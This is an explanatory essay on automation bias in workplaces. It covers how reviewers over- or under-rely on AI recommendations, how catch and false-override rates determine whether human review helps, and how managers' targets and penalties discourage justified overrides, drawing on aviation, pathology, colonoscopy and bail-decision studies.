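# Automation bias in organisations: how managers' trust in an AI system binds their staff, and whether human review corrects its errors

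## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, and so to repeat its errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it now concerns any workplace where software recommends and a person formally decides, such as a hospital, a court or a welfare office. Managers who trust a system can set targets, procedures and staffing levels that leave the staff responsible for the decisions no practical way to disagree with it. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

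In an invented case, a caseworker in a child-protection office opens a referral from a school. Software has given the family a risk score of 3 out of 20 and, because the score is so low, advises closing the file without a visit. A nurse's note in the file describes bruises that do not fit the parents' account. The supervisor's target is for the team to close nine in ten low-score referrals within a day, and anyone who wants to visit such a family needs the supervisor's signature first. The score is wrong, but the caseworker closes the file.

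The score and its advice are a *recommendation*, meaning any score, forecast, ranking or draft that a system gives to a person who formally decides. The caseworker is the *reviewer*, who must accept, change or reject it. A visit would have been an *override*, a decision that departs from the recommendation. *Discretion* is the practical freedom to override without needing permission or risking a penalty, and this caseworker had very little. Closing the file was a *commission error* because the caseworker acted on a wrong recommendation. If the office had instead used software that only raises alarms, missing the bruises because no alarm came would have been an *omission error*.

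### From the cockpit to AI

The term dates from the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied how people behave around flight computers that detect faults and recommend actions. The aviation industry had introduced these aids to reduce human error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka argued that they might also create new kinds of error, and distinguished omission from commission errors much as above. Her group measured omission errors by checking whether people with an automated monitor in a flight simulation missed events that people without one noticed. Commission errors can't be measured this way, because people without the monitor receive no directives to follow.

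A related term, *complacency*, means that people detect a system's malfunctions less well when automation does the work than when they do it by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not eliminate it. Roughly, complacency concerns where people direct their attention, and automation bias concerns what they then decide. But Romeo and Conti, who use the terms interchangeably, reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) and found that researchers still disagree about whether these are two phenomena or one.

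The idea has carried over to AI largely unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and says that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition. It adds that the bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI Act names.

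### Believing, not checking and obeying

The office's records would show a low score and a closed file, which could have at least three explanations. The caseworker may have read the nurse's note and decided that software built on data from thousands of past families was more likely to be right. The caseworker may never have opened the note. Or the caseworker may have read it, thought the score was wrong, and closed the file anyway because the team was behind on its target.

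*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a machine without looking at evidence available to them, from "strong" automation bias, in which they consider contrary evidence but still give the machine more weight. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, which looks more like weak bias. They were also less likely to fix one when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI, which looks more like strong bias.

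If a system is right more often than the caseworker, deferring to it may be rational even if it occasionally leads to a bad outcome. This is a serious objection to treating belief as a bias at all. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a person's low confidence does not settle whether their trust fits what the system can do. They give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still defers to it about a gig worker because of its good general record. Their reply seems right, but it means that whether a reviewer was biased depends on what they knew about the particular case, which a wrong decision alone cannot establish.

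Jovchevski and colleagues do not count obeying a system as automation bias. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable, yet preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. These people had no mistaken belief about the tools to correct. Neither did the caseworker who doubted the score, so a training course on automation bias would teach this person nothing new. A different target, or a rule that lets staff make a visit without a signature, would change the decision, and only management can make those changes. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly exclude errors caused by unreasonable workload, because a reviewer who has no time to verify anything makes errors that come from how someone arranged the work.

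*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition, in which the organisation is one of three sources of automation bias, alongside the user and the technical design. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses older terms from Parasuraman and Victor Riley that keep the managerial failing separate: *misuse* is over-reliance, *disuse* is under-reliance, and *abuse* is the imposition of automation without regard to the people it affects. The narrower usage is more helpful for working out what to fix, but one kind of failing can lead to another. A caseworker who at first only obeys, but learns that raising doubts changes nothing, will probably stop opening the nurse's notes to check. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that institutional incentives can, over time, foster uncritical thinking.

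### Why high agreement does not prove bias

The easiest measure for an organisation to collect is *adherence*, or how often reviewers follow the recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. High adherence does not by itself show automation bias. Suppose a caseworker and a program each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, err independently, and never see each other's answers. They will agree in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 when both are right, plus 0.05 × 0.05 when both are wrong), even though neither influences the other.

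People and machines often make the same mistakes, so agreement with a wrong output doesn't prove automation bias either. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. In 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong but the person's first answer was right. That leaves roughly 10% of all cases in which both had made the same mistake before the AI's advice could influence the person.

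For this reason most experimenters now ask people to decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They warn against two common measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people switch after seeing its advice, because neither takes account of whether the advice was correct. On yes-or-no questions, only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict are informative; as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts it, reliance "cannot be inferred" when the two already match. That leaves four patterns:

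| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance on the machine |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the machine |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance on the machine |

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied the same logic to 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment; 29 of these changes improved the answer and 38 overturned a correct one. Those 38 make up the 7% automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report, which is close to the 6–11% found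 in earlier medical studies. The rate would be higher as a share of the AI's wrong estimates alone, because the 560 estimates include every case where the AI was right.

The table also shows under-reliance, which was the bigger problem in Berger and colleagues' data. When the AI disagreed with people, they took its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Across all cases, people kept a wrong answer despite good advice about 14% of the time and gave up a right answer for bad advice less than 3% of the time, so a study that counted only over-reliance would have missed most of these errors.

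*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how often people should accept an AI system's suggestions. It lists several tests for excessive acceptance, such as whether the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy, or whether it is higher for wrong suggestions than for right ones. Comparing acceptance with accuracy is a weak test by itself, because a reviewer who rejects 10% of a 90%-accurate system's suggestions at random would pass it.

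### Catch rate and false-override rate

Judging whether review helps takes three numbers. The *machine error rate*, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of those errors that reviewers correct. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones. Review removes *e* × *c* of errors per case and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so for yes-or-no decisions it reduces errors only if

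*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the child-protection software handles 1,000 referrals and gets 100 wrong, so *e* is 10%. The caseworkers override it 50 times, so adherence is 95% whichever outputs they override. If 40 of the overrides fix errors and 10 spoil correct outputs, then *c* is 40%, *f* is about 1.1%, and 70 errors remain (100 − 40 + 10), 30% fewer than without review. If the overrides instead fall at random, about 5 will fix errors and 45 will spoil correct outputs, leaving about 140 errors, 40% more than without review.

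When the only answers are yes and no, the condition for review to reduce errors is that more than half of all overrides are right. That gets harder to meet as the software improves. If the good caseworkers keep the same *c* and *f* but the software errs in 1% of cases, it gets 10 of 1,000 referrals wrong. The caseworkers correct 4 of those errors but override 11 correct answers, which leaves 17 errors. For review to reduce errors, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false-override rate when *e* is 10%, and more than 99 times when *e* is 1%.

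The inequality counts every mistake equally, but an office might reasonably accept several needless visits to prevent one missed case of abuse. It would then give the errors it catches more weight than the ones it introduces. Also, when an output can be wrong in many ways, as a written report can, a reviewer may rightly reject it and still fail to correct it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied reviewers that were language models, not people. A model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer but produced no significant gain in accuracy. It rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and only 15% of its rejections led to a repaired answer.

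The two rates also tend to move together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, a model from psychology in which a person tries to pick out a faint signal from noise. Here *c* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The model separates a person's readiness to raise the alarm from their ability to tell signal from noise. A supervisor who demands more overrides will get more correct and more mistaken ones. To raise *c* without raising *f*, people must get better at telling good advice from bad. More time per file, or information that the software lacks, might help. Berger and colleagues fitted a model of this type to their data and concluded that people were too poor at telling good advice from bad and also relied on advice too little.

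All three numbers require knowing the right answer. Experimenters know it because they choose the cases, but organisations often don't. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that for many decisions under human oversight, the unbiased, true outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify, which makes automation bias hard to prove in any given system. The child-protection office could easily read its adherence from a log, but to estimate *c* or *f* it would have to take a sample of past referrals, including ones it closed without a visit, and find out what happened to the children.

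## Why do competent reviewers accept a wrong answer from a machine?

The caseworker in the child-protection office knows what unexplained bruises can mean, but the wrong score still led to a closed file. Psychologists have found several ways this can happen to a capable person. Most are more or less likely depending on things a manager controls, such as how many jobs someone does at once or how long a missing record takes to arrive.

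### The flight-simulation experiment

In a classic experiment, published as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people in a flight simulation made fewer mistakes when a computer monitored the aircraft's systems and advised them. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over the eight flights.

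Half of the students also had an automated aid that signalled these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid missed six events, and at six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in either way and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Judging by the totals in Skitka's report, students without the aid responded correctly to almost all of the six events where the aid gave a wrong directive. The gauges and the map were evidently easy enough to read for people who had to rely on them alone.

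The aid still improved overall performance. Over all 100 events, students with the aid scored 88.7 and students without it scored 83.7. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid responded correctly about 83 times, against 72 for the others, but on the remaining 12 they gave about 6 fewer correct responses. The students were doing an artificial task with a 1990s interface, so we should not expect the same rates in a hospital or a welfare office. But the experiment does show that an aid can improve people's overall performance while making them much worse at events they would have handled easily on their own.

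### Divided attention and long runs of correct outputs

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute results like these to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whichever one seems to be running well without them. In their model, how much less depends on the person's general readiness to rely on automation, how reliable the system has been and how much other work there is. People then give too little attention to the information behind the machine's output, such as the gauges or the nurse's note, which can lead to both omission and commission errors. Sometimes they look at the contradicting information and still fail to take it in.

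Workload is the working condition that matters most here. In the monitoring experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people rarely overlooked an automated system's failures when watching it was their only job. Organisations often buy software to save time and then fill the saved time with other work. If the child-protection office doubles the number of files each caseworker handles because the software has already sorted them, caseworkers will probably read fewer of the notes.

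Skitka's tracking result fits this account poorly. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also found the task as difficult as the other group did. The aid may have let them watch the gauges less without any benefit elsewhere, but the experiment did not measure where they were looking.

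People also check a reliable system less, because skipping the check usually does no harm. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which people who use a system without incident come to rely on it more, and so become less likely to discover the failures that would make them more careful. Suppose a caseworker handles ten low-score referrals a week and the software gets 1% of them wrong. That is about one error every ten weeks, but the caseworker may not hear about any of these errors for years, because a closed file rarely produces any news of the child. If the office never tells its staff how closed cases turned out, the software's record will look close to perfect to them.

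Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited laboratory research on vigilance.

### Anchoring on the machine's number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, whether or not it is relevant. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in their 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert judged the same 20 images in both rounds, and in each round half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts an expert's final estimate from the two earlier numbers:

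final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

When the AI's estimate was 10 percentage points higher, the final estimate was typically 4.4 points higher, and the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier judgement.

Giving weight to the AI's estimate is not irrational in itself. Averaging two imperfect estimates is often better than using one, and the experts' average error fell from roughly 14 percentage points alone to 12 with the AI. The harm comes from the cases where the AI is worse than the expert. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the bad advice still influenced them.

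These weights probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, because no group judged the images twice without AI. An expert who looks at an image again after two weeks will often give a different answer, and if the second answer is better, it will be closer to an accurate AI estimate even if the AI had no effect. The same problem affects the count of right answers that turned wrong.

Experts gave up right answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected the countdown to make this more common. The experts did put more weight on the AI's number with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41). When they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, the new answer was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be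 chance. The researchers point out that a countdown is unlike the pressure in a real laboratory, which comes from the number of specimens waiting. They also found the experts reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first answers, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and they doubt that automation bias was the main bias involved.

An organisation can affect anchoring through the order in which it shows information on screen. If the score of 3 is at the top of the file, the caseworker already thinks of the family as low-risk when they reach the nurse's note. Rosbach and colleagues did not vary the order within the assisted round, so their study does not measure how much hiding the number until the expert has answered would help.

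### The cost of checking and the authority of the system

Checking takes up the caseworker's time and usually finds nothing, and the harm from a missed error falls on the child in the case. Suppose that reading a whole file takes 15 minutes and reveals the software's error half the time when there is one. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a caseworker has to read 20 files on average to find one error, which takes five hours. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, finding one error takes 200 files and 50 hours. The better the software gets, the harder it is to justify those hours to a supervisor who counts closed files.

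Missing records make checking even harder. If the nurse's note sits in a health service's database that caseworkers can reach only by telephone, many of them won't call. This fits the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took more effort. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies found automation bias even in people who had only one task. They take this as a sign that the difficulty of verifying an output may contribute to the bias independently of competition for attention.

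In the flight simulation, though, checking took only a glance, and the students still followed most of the wrong directives. On average they underestimated the aid, thinking its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Their view of whose job it was to watch the instruments seems to have mattered more. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was 0.66. These answers came from 39 people after the task, and some may have been rationalising their behaviour. Still, the answers suggest that people can defer to a system they know is fallible if they think checking is its job.

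The way an organisation introduces a system influences how readily reviewers accept its answers. A manager who presents the system's score as the work of experts, and asks for a signature only from reviewers who disagree with it, is in effect telling staff that the software does the assessing.

The pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, so an office that gives review to its newest staff should probably expect more deference. Rosbach and colleagues add that experienced people may also ignore more good advice. The pathologists felt more confident when they could see the AI's estimate (3.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 without it), and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure may therefore get the most reassuring answers from the people who deferred most.

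### Loss of skill

Everything so far assumes that the reviewer would spot the error if they looked properly, which may not stay true. Bainbridge's main argument in *Ironies of Automation* was that automation takes away the practice its overseer needs. Designers counted on operators to take over when the automation failed, but people keep a skill by using it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. She thought the first overseers of an automated plant would cope because they had once run it by hand, but that later ones would lack this experience. The systems that need human help least often may therefore require the most spending on training.

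Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a reviewer who cannot follow those decisions in the time available has no good way of knowing which ones to reject.

There is still little direct evidence of skill loss in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found such evidence in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced software for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three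 months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

This finding is an early warning more than a settled result. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but a seasonal change or another difference between the patients could still explain part of it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. A change of habit seems at least as likely, since doctors used to seeing polyps marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are missing.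 Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk had not expected the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

By contrast, a three-year study at one centre found no decline in doctors' unassisted detection after the software arrived. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in an endoscopy journal, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, even without the software, while weaker ones stayed the same. The team included developers of the software, which is a reason for caution, but the study followed doctors for much longer than the Polish one did. It remains unclear whether experienced doctors lose skill in this way. Neither study deals with people who learned the job with the software already in place, the group that worried Bainbridge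 most.

Managers' own judgement might suffer too. *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, by Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues (*Academy of Management Review*, 2026), presents a theoretical model of how generative AI could affect phronesis, the practical wisdom that managers acquire through experience. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, the model predicts that managers under intense time pressure will use generative AI as a shortcut, stop asking important questions, and gradually lose the ability to handle such problems themselves. It also predicts that managers who know they must justify their decisions may sharpen their judgement, because they have to fill the gaps in the AI's explanations themselves. Both predictions are plausible but still need testing. If the first is right, the supervisor who set the target for closing low-score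 referrals may lose the feel for casework needed to see why the target is dangerous.

### Why training leaves most of these conditions in place

Training can do some good. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka's group explained omission and commission errors to some of them and told them how to avoid both. These students followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, against 3.84 for students with the usual instructions, but they were no better at noticing events when the aid was silent. Merely telling students that they must verify every directive had no significant effect on either kind of error. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider literature and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

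This is roughly what we would expect from the mechanisms. A course can teach people that the machine is fallible, but the students in the first flight experiment already knew that. It cannot free up the attention that other tasks require. After the course, a caseworker will still see the score at the top of the screen and still have to telephone for the nurse's note. Errors will be as rare as before, and most will still go undiscovered.

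A course on where a particular system tends to fail might help more, since it would show caseworkers which files need the 15 minutes, but they would still need that time. They also need time to assess some referrals from scratch, without seeing the score, to keep up the skill to disagree with it. Caseworkers can't authorise this time themselves, so their supervisor has to do it and accept that the team will close fewer files in a day.

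## Why do staff follow a recommendation they doubt?

A caseworker who reads the nurse's note and thinks the score of 3 is wrong can visit the family or close the file. A visit requires the supervisor's signature, and if the bruises have an innocent explanation, the caseworker has missed a target for nothing. If the caseworker closes the file, they are agreeing with software that the supervisor trusts. Economists model this choice using the consequences of each kind of mistake for the person who makes it, which can be very different from the consequences for the child.

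### The extra cost of being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assume that reviewers want the same outcomes as their organisation, except that a mistake is worse for reviewers if they made it by departing from the recommendation.

In the model, a reviewer chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In the child-protection office, visiting is safe and closing the file is risky. If a needless visit costs *V* and a missed case of abuse costs *M*, the caseworker should close the file only when the probability of abuse is no higher than

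*V* / (*V* + *M*)

If missing abuse is nine times as bad as a needless visit, this threshold is 10%, and the caseworker should visit any family where the chance of abuse is higher.

Now suppose the software advises closing the file, and a needless visit made against that advice costs the caseworker an extra *D*, perhaps as a reprimand. The threshold becomes

(*V* + *D*) / (*V* + *M* + *D*)

With *V* = 1, *M* = 9 and *D* = 2, it rises to 3/12, or 25%. A caseworker who has taken the score into account and still puts the chance of abuse at 20% ought to visit but will close the file.

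McLaughlin and Spiess suggest an institutional and a psychological reason why staff may be reluctant to override a recommendation. The institutional reason is that they may have to justify a bad outcome. A doctor whose patient is harmed may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager will find a bad hire harder to explain if a test had advised against it. The psychological reason is that people tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they may measure a loss against what would have happened if they had followed the advice. If so, staff would still be somewhat reluctant to override a recommendation even if nobody punished them for it.

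They prove that a larger extra penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation never reduces adherence. They also prove that as the penalty grows without limit, reviewers stop making such mistakes because they depart from the recommendation only when they are certain. The organisation never gains from the extra penalty and usually loses, since reviewers stop acting on information the software lacks. In some settings, the organisation would do better to give them no recommendation.

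In one of their examples, two clues, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, determine whether a child is in danger. The caseworker sees one clue, the software has the other, and the child is in danger if they add up to at least 1. If missing a child in danger and making a needless visit are equally bad, a caseworker working alone gets 25% of cases wrong. If the software advises a visit whenever its own clue is above one half, a caseworker with nothing to fear from overriding it gets only 12.5% wrong. If wrongly overriding the advice is four times as bad for the caseworker as any other mistake, the error rate is 17%. As the penalty grows, the error rate climbs back towards 25%, and the benefit of combining the two clues disappears. If the software were less accurate than the caseworker, a large enough penalty would make the results worse than having no software.

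Staff often face a larger penalty for one kind of wrong override than for the other. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, because that person never had the chance to show it. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about unnecessary medical tests and rejected job applicants. By this reasoning, caseworkers should find it fairly easy to override the system in favour of a visit, since the public rarely gets angry about a needless one. In the invented office, the supervisor's target reverses this pressure by making every extra visit visible within a day, while a missed case of abuse may never come to light.

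### How sure does a reviewer have to be?

A simplified version of the model, meant only as an illustration, puts these pressures into one inequality. Suppose the decision is a yes-or-no one and the reviewer thinks the machine is wrong with probability *p*. Any error costs the reviewer *L*, an error made after an override brings extra blame *B*, and overriding takes effort *k*. Following the machine then has an expected cost of *pL*. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*) + *k*, because the reviewer pays for the effort in every case and for the error and the blame only if the machine was right. Overriding pays only if

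*pL* > (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*) + *k*

which is the same as

*p* > (*L* + *B* + *k*) / (2*L* + *B*)

With *L* set to 1, the reviewer needs to be this sure:

| Extra blame *B* | Effort *k* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Suppose the caseworkers think the score is 70% likely to be wrong in each of 100 files, and it is wrong in 70 of them. If they overrode the score in all 100, they would make 30 errors. With the blame and effort in the bottom row, they follow it in all 100 and make 70 errors.

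Blame for wrong overrides can't deter reviewers who are certain, because they don't expect to be wrong. However large *B* becomes, the threshold stays below 1 as long as the effort of overriding, *k*, is smaller than the loss from the error, *L*. But if *k* is at least as large as *L*, reviewers will never override, even when certain. A penalty that falls on every override, right or wrong, belongs in *k*, so it can deter even reviewers who are certain.

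A recommendation can also give the reviewer an excuse for following it. If "the system advised it" halves the penalty for wrongly following a recommendation, the reviewer must be more than 67% sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it, even if overriding brings no extra blame or effort.

A high threshold for overriding can be useful. If caseworkers who feel 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong are right only 40% of the time, a penalty that stops them from overriding will prevent more errors than it causes. Whether the penalty helps depends on how often reviewers' doubts are correct. An organisation would do better to measure this than to guess, since a penalty also discourages reviewers whose doubts are well founded.

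### What happened when bail judges received recommendations

It is hard to show outside a laboratory that a recommendation changes decisions for reasons other than the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) does so using a change in Kentucky law.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer describes the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge sets bail within a few minutes. Before June 2011, the officer could also tell the judge whether a checklist algorithm rated the defendant's risk of a new arrest or missed court date as low, moderate or high. A law that took effect that month kept the same risk calculation but added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. Because the risk level was already available to judges, the recommendation should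 have changed very little if it worked only by informing them.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The rate of lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%.

Some of that increase may have come from judges learning the risk level, because the law also required them to consider it and some had apparently not been doing so. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the law, and adjusts for the rest. For defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself raised the share of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points from a base of 16%, an increase of 30–40%. Albright also looked at people with minor charges and none of the algorithm's risk factors,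 whom any judge would recognise as low-risk without help. The share of lenient decisions also rose for them, by about 15 points from 66%.

These judges could override the recommendation with almost no effort, since they only had to give the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" would do. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced their liability, because a judge who released someone who then committed a crime could now point to the law. Albright supports this with anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

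The liability explanation fits the results, but Albright's data don't record why any judge decided as they did. Judges might equally have read the recommendation as the legislature's view of how lenient bail should be, and followed it out of duty. If fear of blame had been keeping judges from releasing people they thought harmless, the recommendation freed them to act on their own judgement rather than making them follow advice they doubted. The same mechanism can have either effect, depending on what the reviewer would have preferred without the fear.

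If 31% of decisions were lenient before and the recommendation of leniency added 15 percentage points, Kentucky judges still went against it in roughly half of the cases it covered. But the state strongly influenced decisions by choosing which risk scores led to a lenient recommendation. Judges had been granting lenient bail in 32% of all cases, and the law recommended it in 90%. The same scores would have supported a much stricter rule. Whether the extra leniency was an improvement depends on whether judges had been too harsh before, which is quite possible if only their lenient mistakes could have consequences for them.

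Elections provide another way to test whether fear makes people follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little. Judges learn nothing new about the algorithm's accuracy from an approaching election, so greater trust in it is unlikely to explain the change. However, judges who want to look tough on crime might detain more people before an election with or without an algorithm's support.

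### Managers who penalise overrides

For most reviewers, the disapproval that matters is their manager's. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam studied this relationship in a laboratory experiment. Some participants received a model's recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as their managers, then set their bonuses. The researchers varied whether managers could see all, one or none of the recommendations. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had overridden the recommendation, even when doing so led to a better result.

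Research presented in Kremer's seminar *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024) set out to test a suspicion that managers press staff to follow an algorithm while reserving the right to blame them if things go badly. According to the abstract, managers blamed decision-makers for overriding the algorithm, even though the managers knew that such overrides tended to serve their own interests. The decision-makers then relied too little on their own knowledge.

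In the simplified model, a smaller bonus for a correct override is part of *k*, what staff lose each time they override the system, so this may be the most damaging of the findings. It is also one of the least well documented. The only public accounts of the experiment are the abstract and the press release, which says the full paper is available on request. Neither gives the number of participants or says how much bonuses fell. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reported that workers face such penalties "in many organisations", but a laboratory experiment can't show how common they are. For now, the experiment gives an organisation reason to check its own bonus decisions, but it is weak evidence of what happens elsewhere.

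Managers can make it harder to override a recommendation without meaning to punish anyone. In a study of hotel pricing, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner looked at managers who receive price recommendations from software and set the final prices themselves. According to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the University of Salzburg, these managers found prices hard to adjust because there were so many recommendations. Requiring people to explain their overrides has a similar effect. In earlier research on sales forecasting by Fildes and Goodwin, people who had to write down their reasons for adjusting a forecast made fewer and smaller adjustments. Some of the adjustments they didn't make were probably bad ones, since an explanation is hardest to write when there is no good reason to give. But a busy person with a good reason may also decide that explaining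 it isn't worth the trouble.

### Whether an algorithm can take the blame

Following advice is safest when other people accept the adviser as an excuse. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with experienced managers who had to forecast sales. They gave each manager a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI. They also varied whether the adviser was "blamable", meaning that the manager's superiors would respect the adviser enough to accept its forecast as an excuse. A respected expert or an AI with a good record would qualify, but a trainee would not.

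When managers could share responsibility with the adviser, they used the advice partly to protect themselves; otherwise, they focused on forecasting accurately. They preferred to share responsibility with a human unless they found the AI socially competent, measured by how easy it seemed to interact with. Managers were paid according to their choices, but the experiment was anonymous and online, so none of them had a real superior to answer to.

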